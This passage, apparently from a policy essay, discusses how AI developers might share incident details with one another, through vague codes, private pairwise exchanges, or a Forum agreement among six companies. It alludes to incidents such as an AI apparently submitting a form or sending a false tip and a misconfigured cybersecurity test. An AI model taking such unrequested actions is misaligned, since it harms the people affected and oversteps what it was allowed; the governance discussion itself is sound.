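The developers could use a vaguer code such as "submitted a form", which fits many incidents but leaves out the details that others need. Or two developers that matched on a supplier could then exchange the details privately, so the rest of the group wouldn't have to learn anything. One developer would still have to trust the other with an account of its failure, and either could decide to say nothing.

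The Forum's agreement already sets rules for such conversations among six companies, but it covers only three subjects. A misconfigured cybersecurity test would probably qualify because it involves offensive cyber capabilities. The false tip probably wouldn't, so two developers that both had that kind of incident would need another agreement before they could safely compare their instructions.
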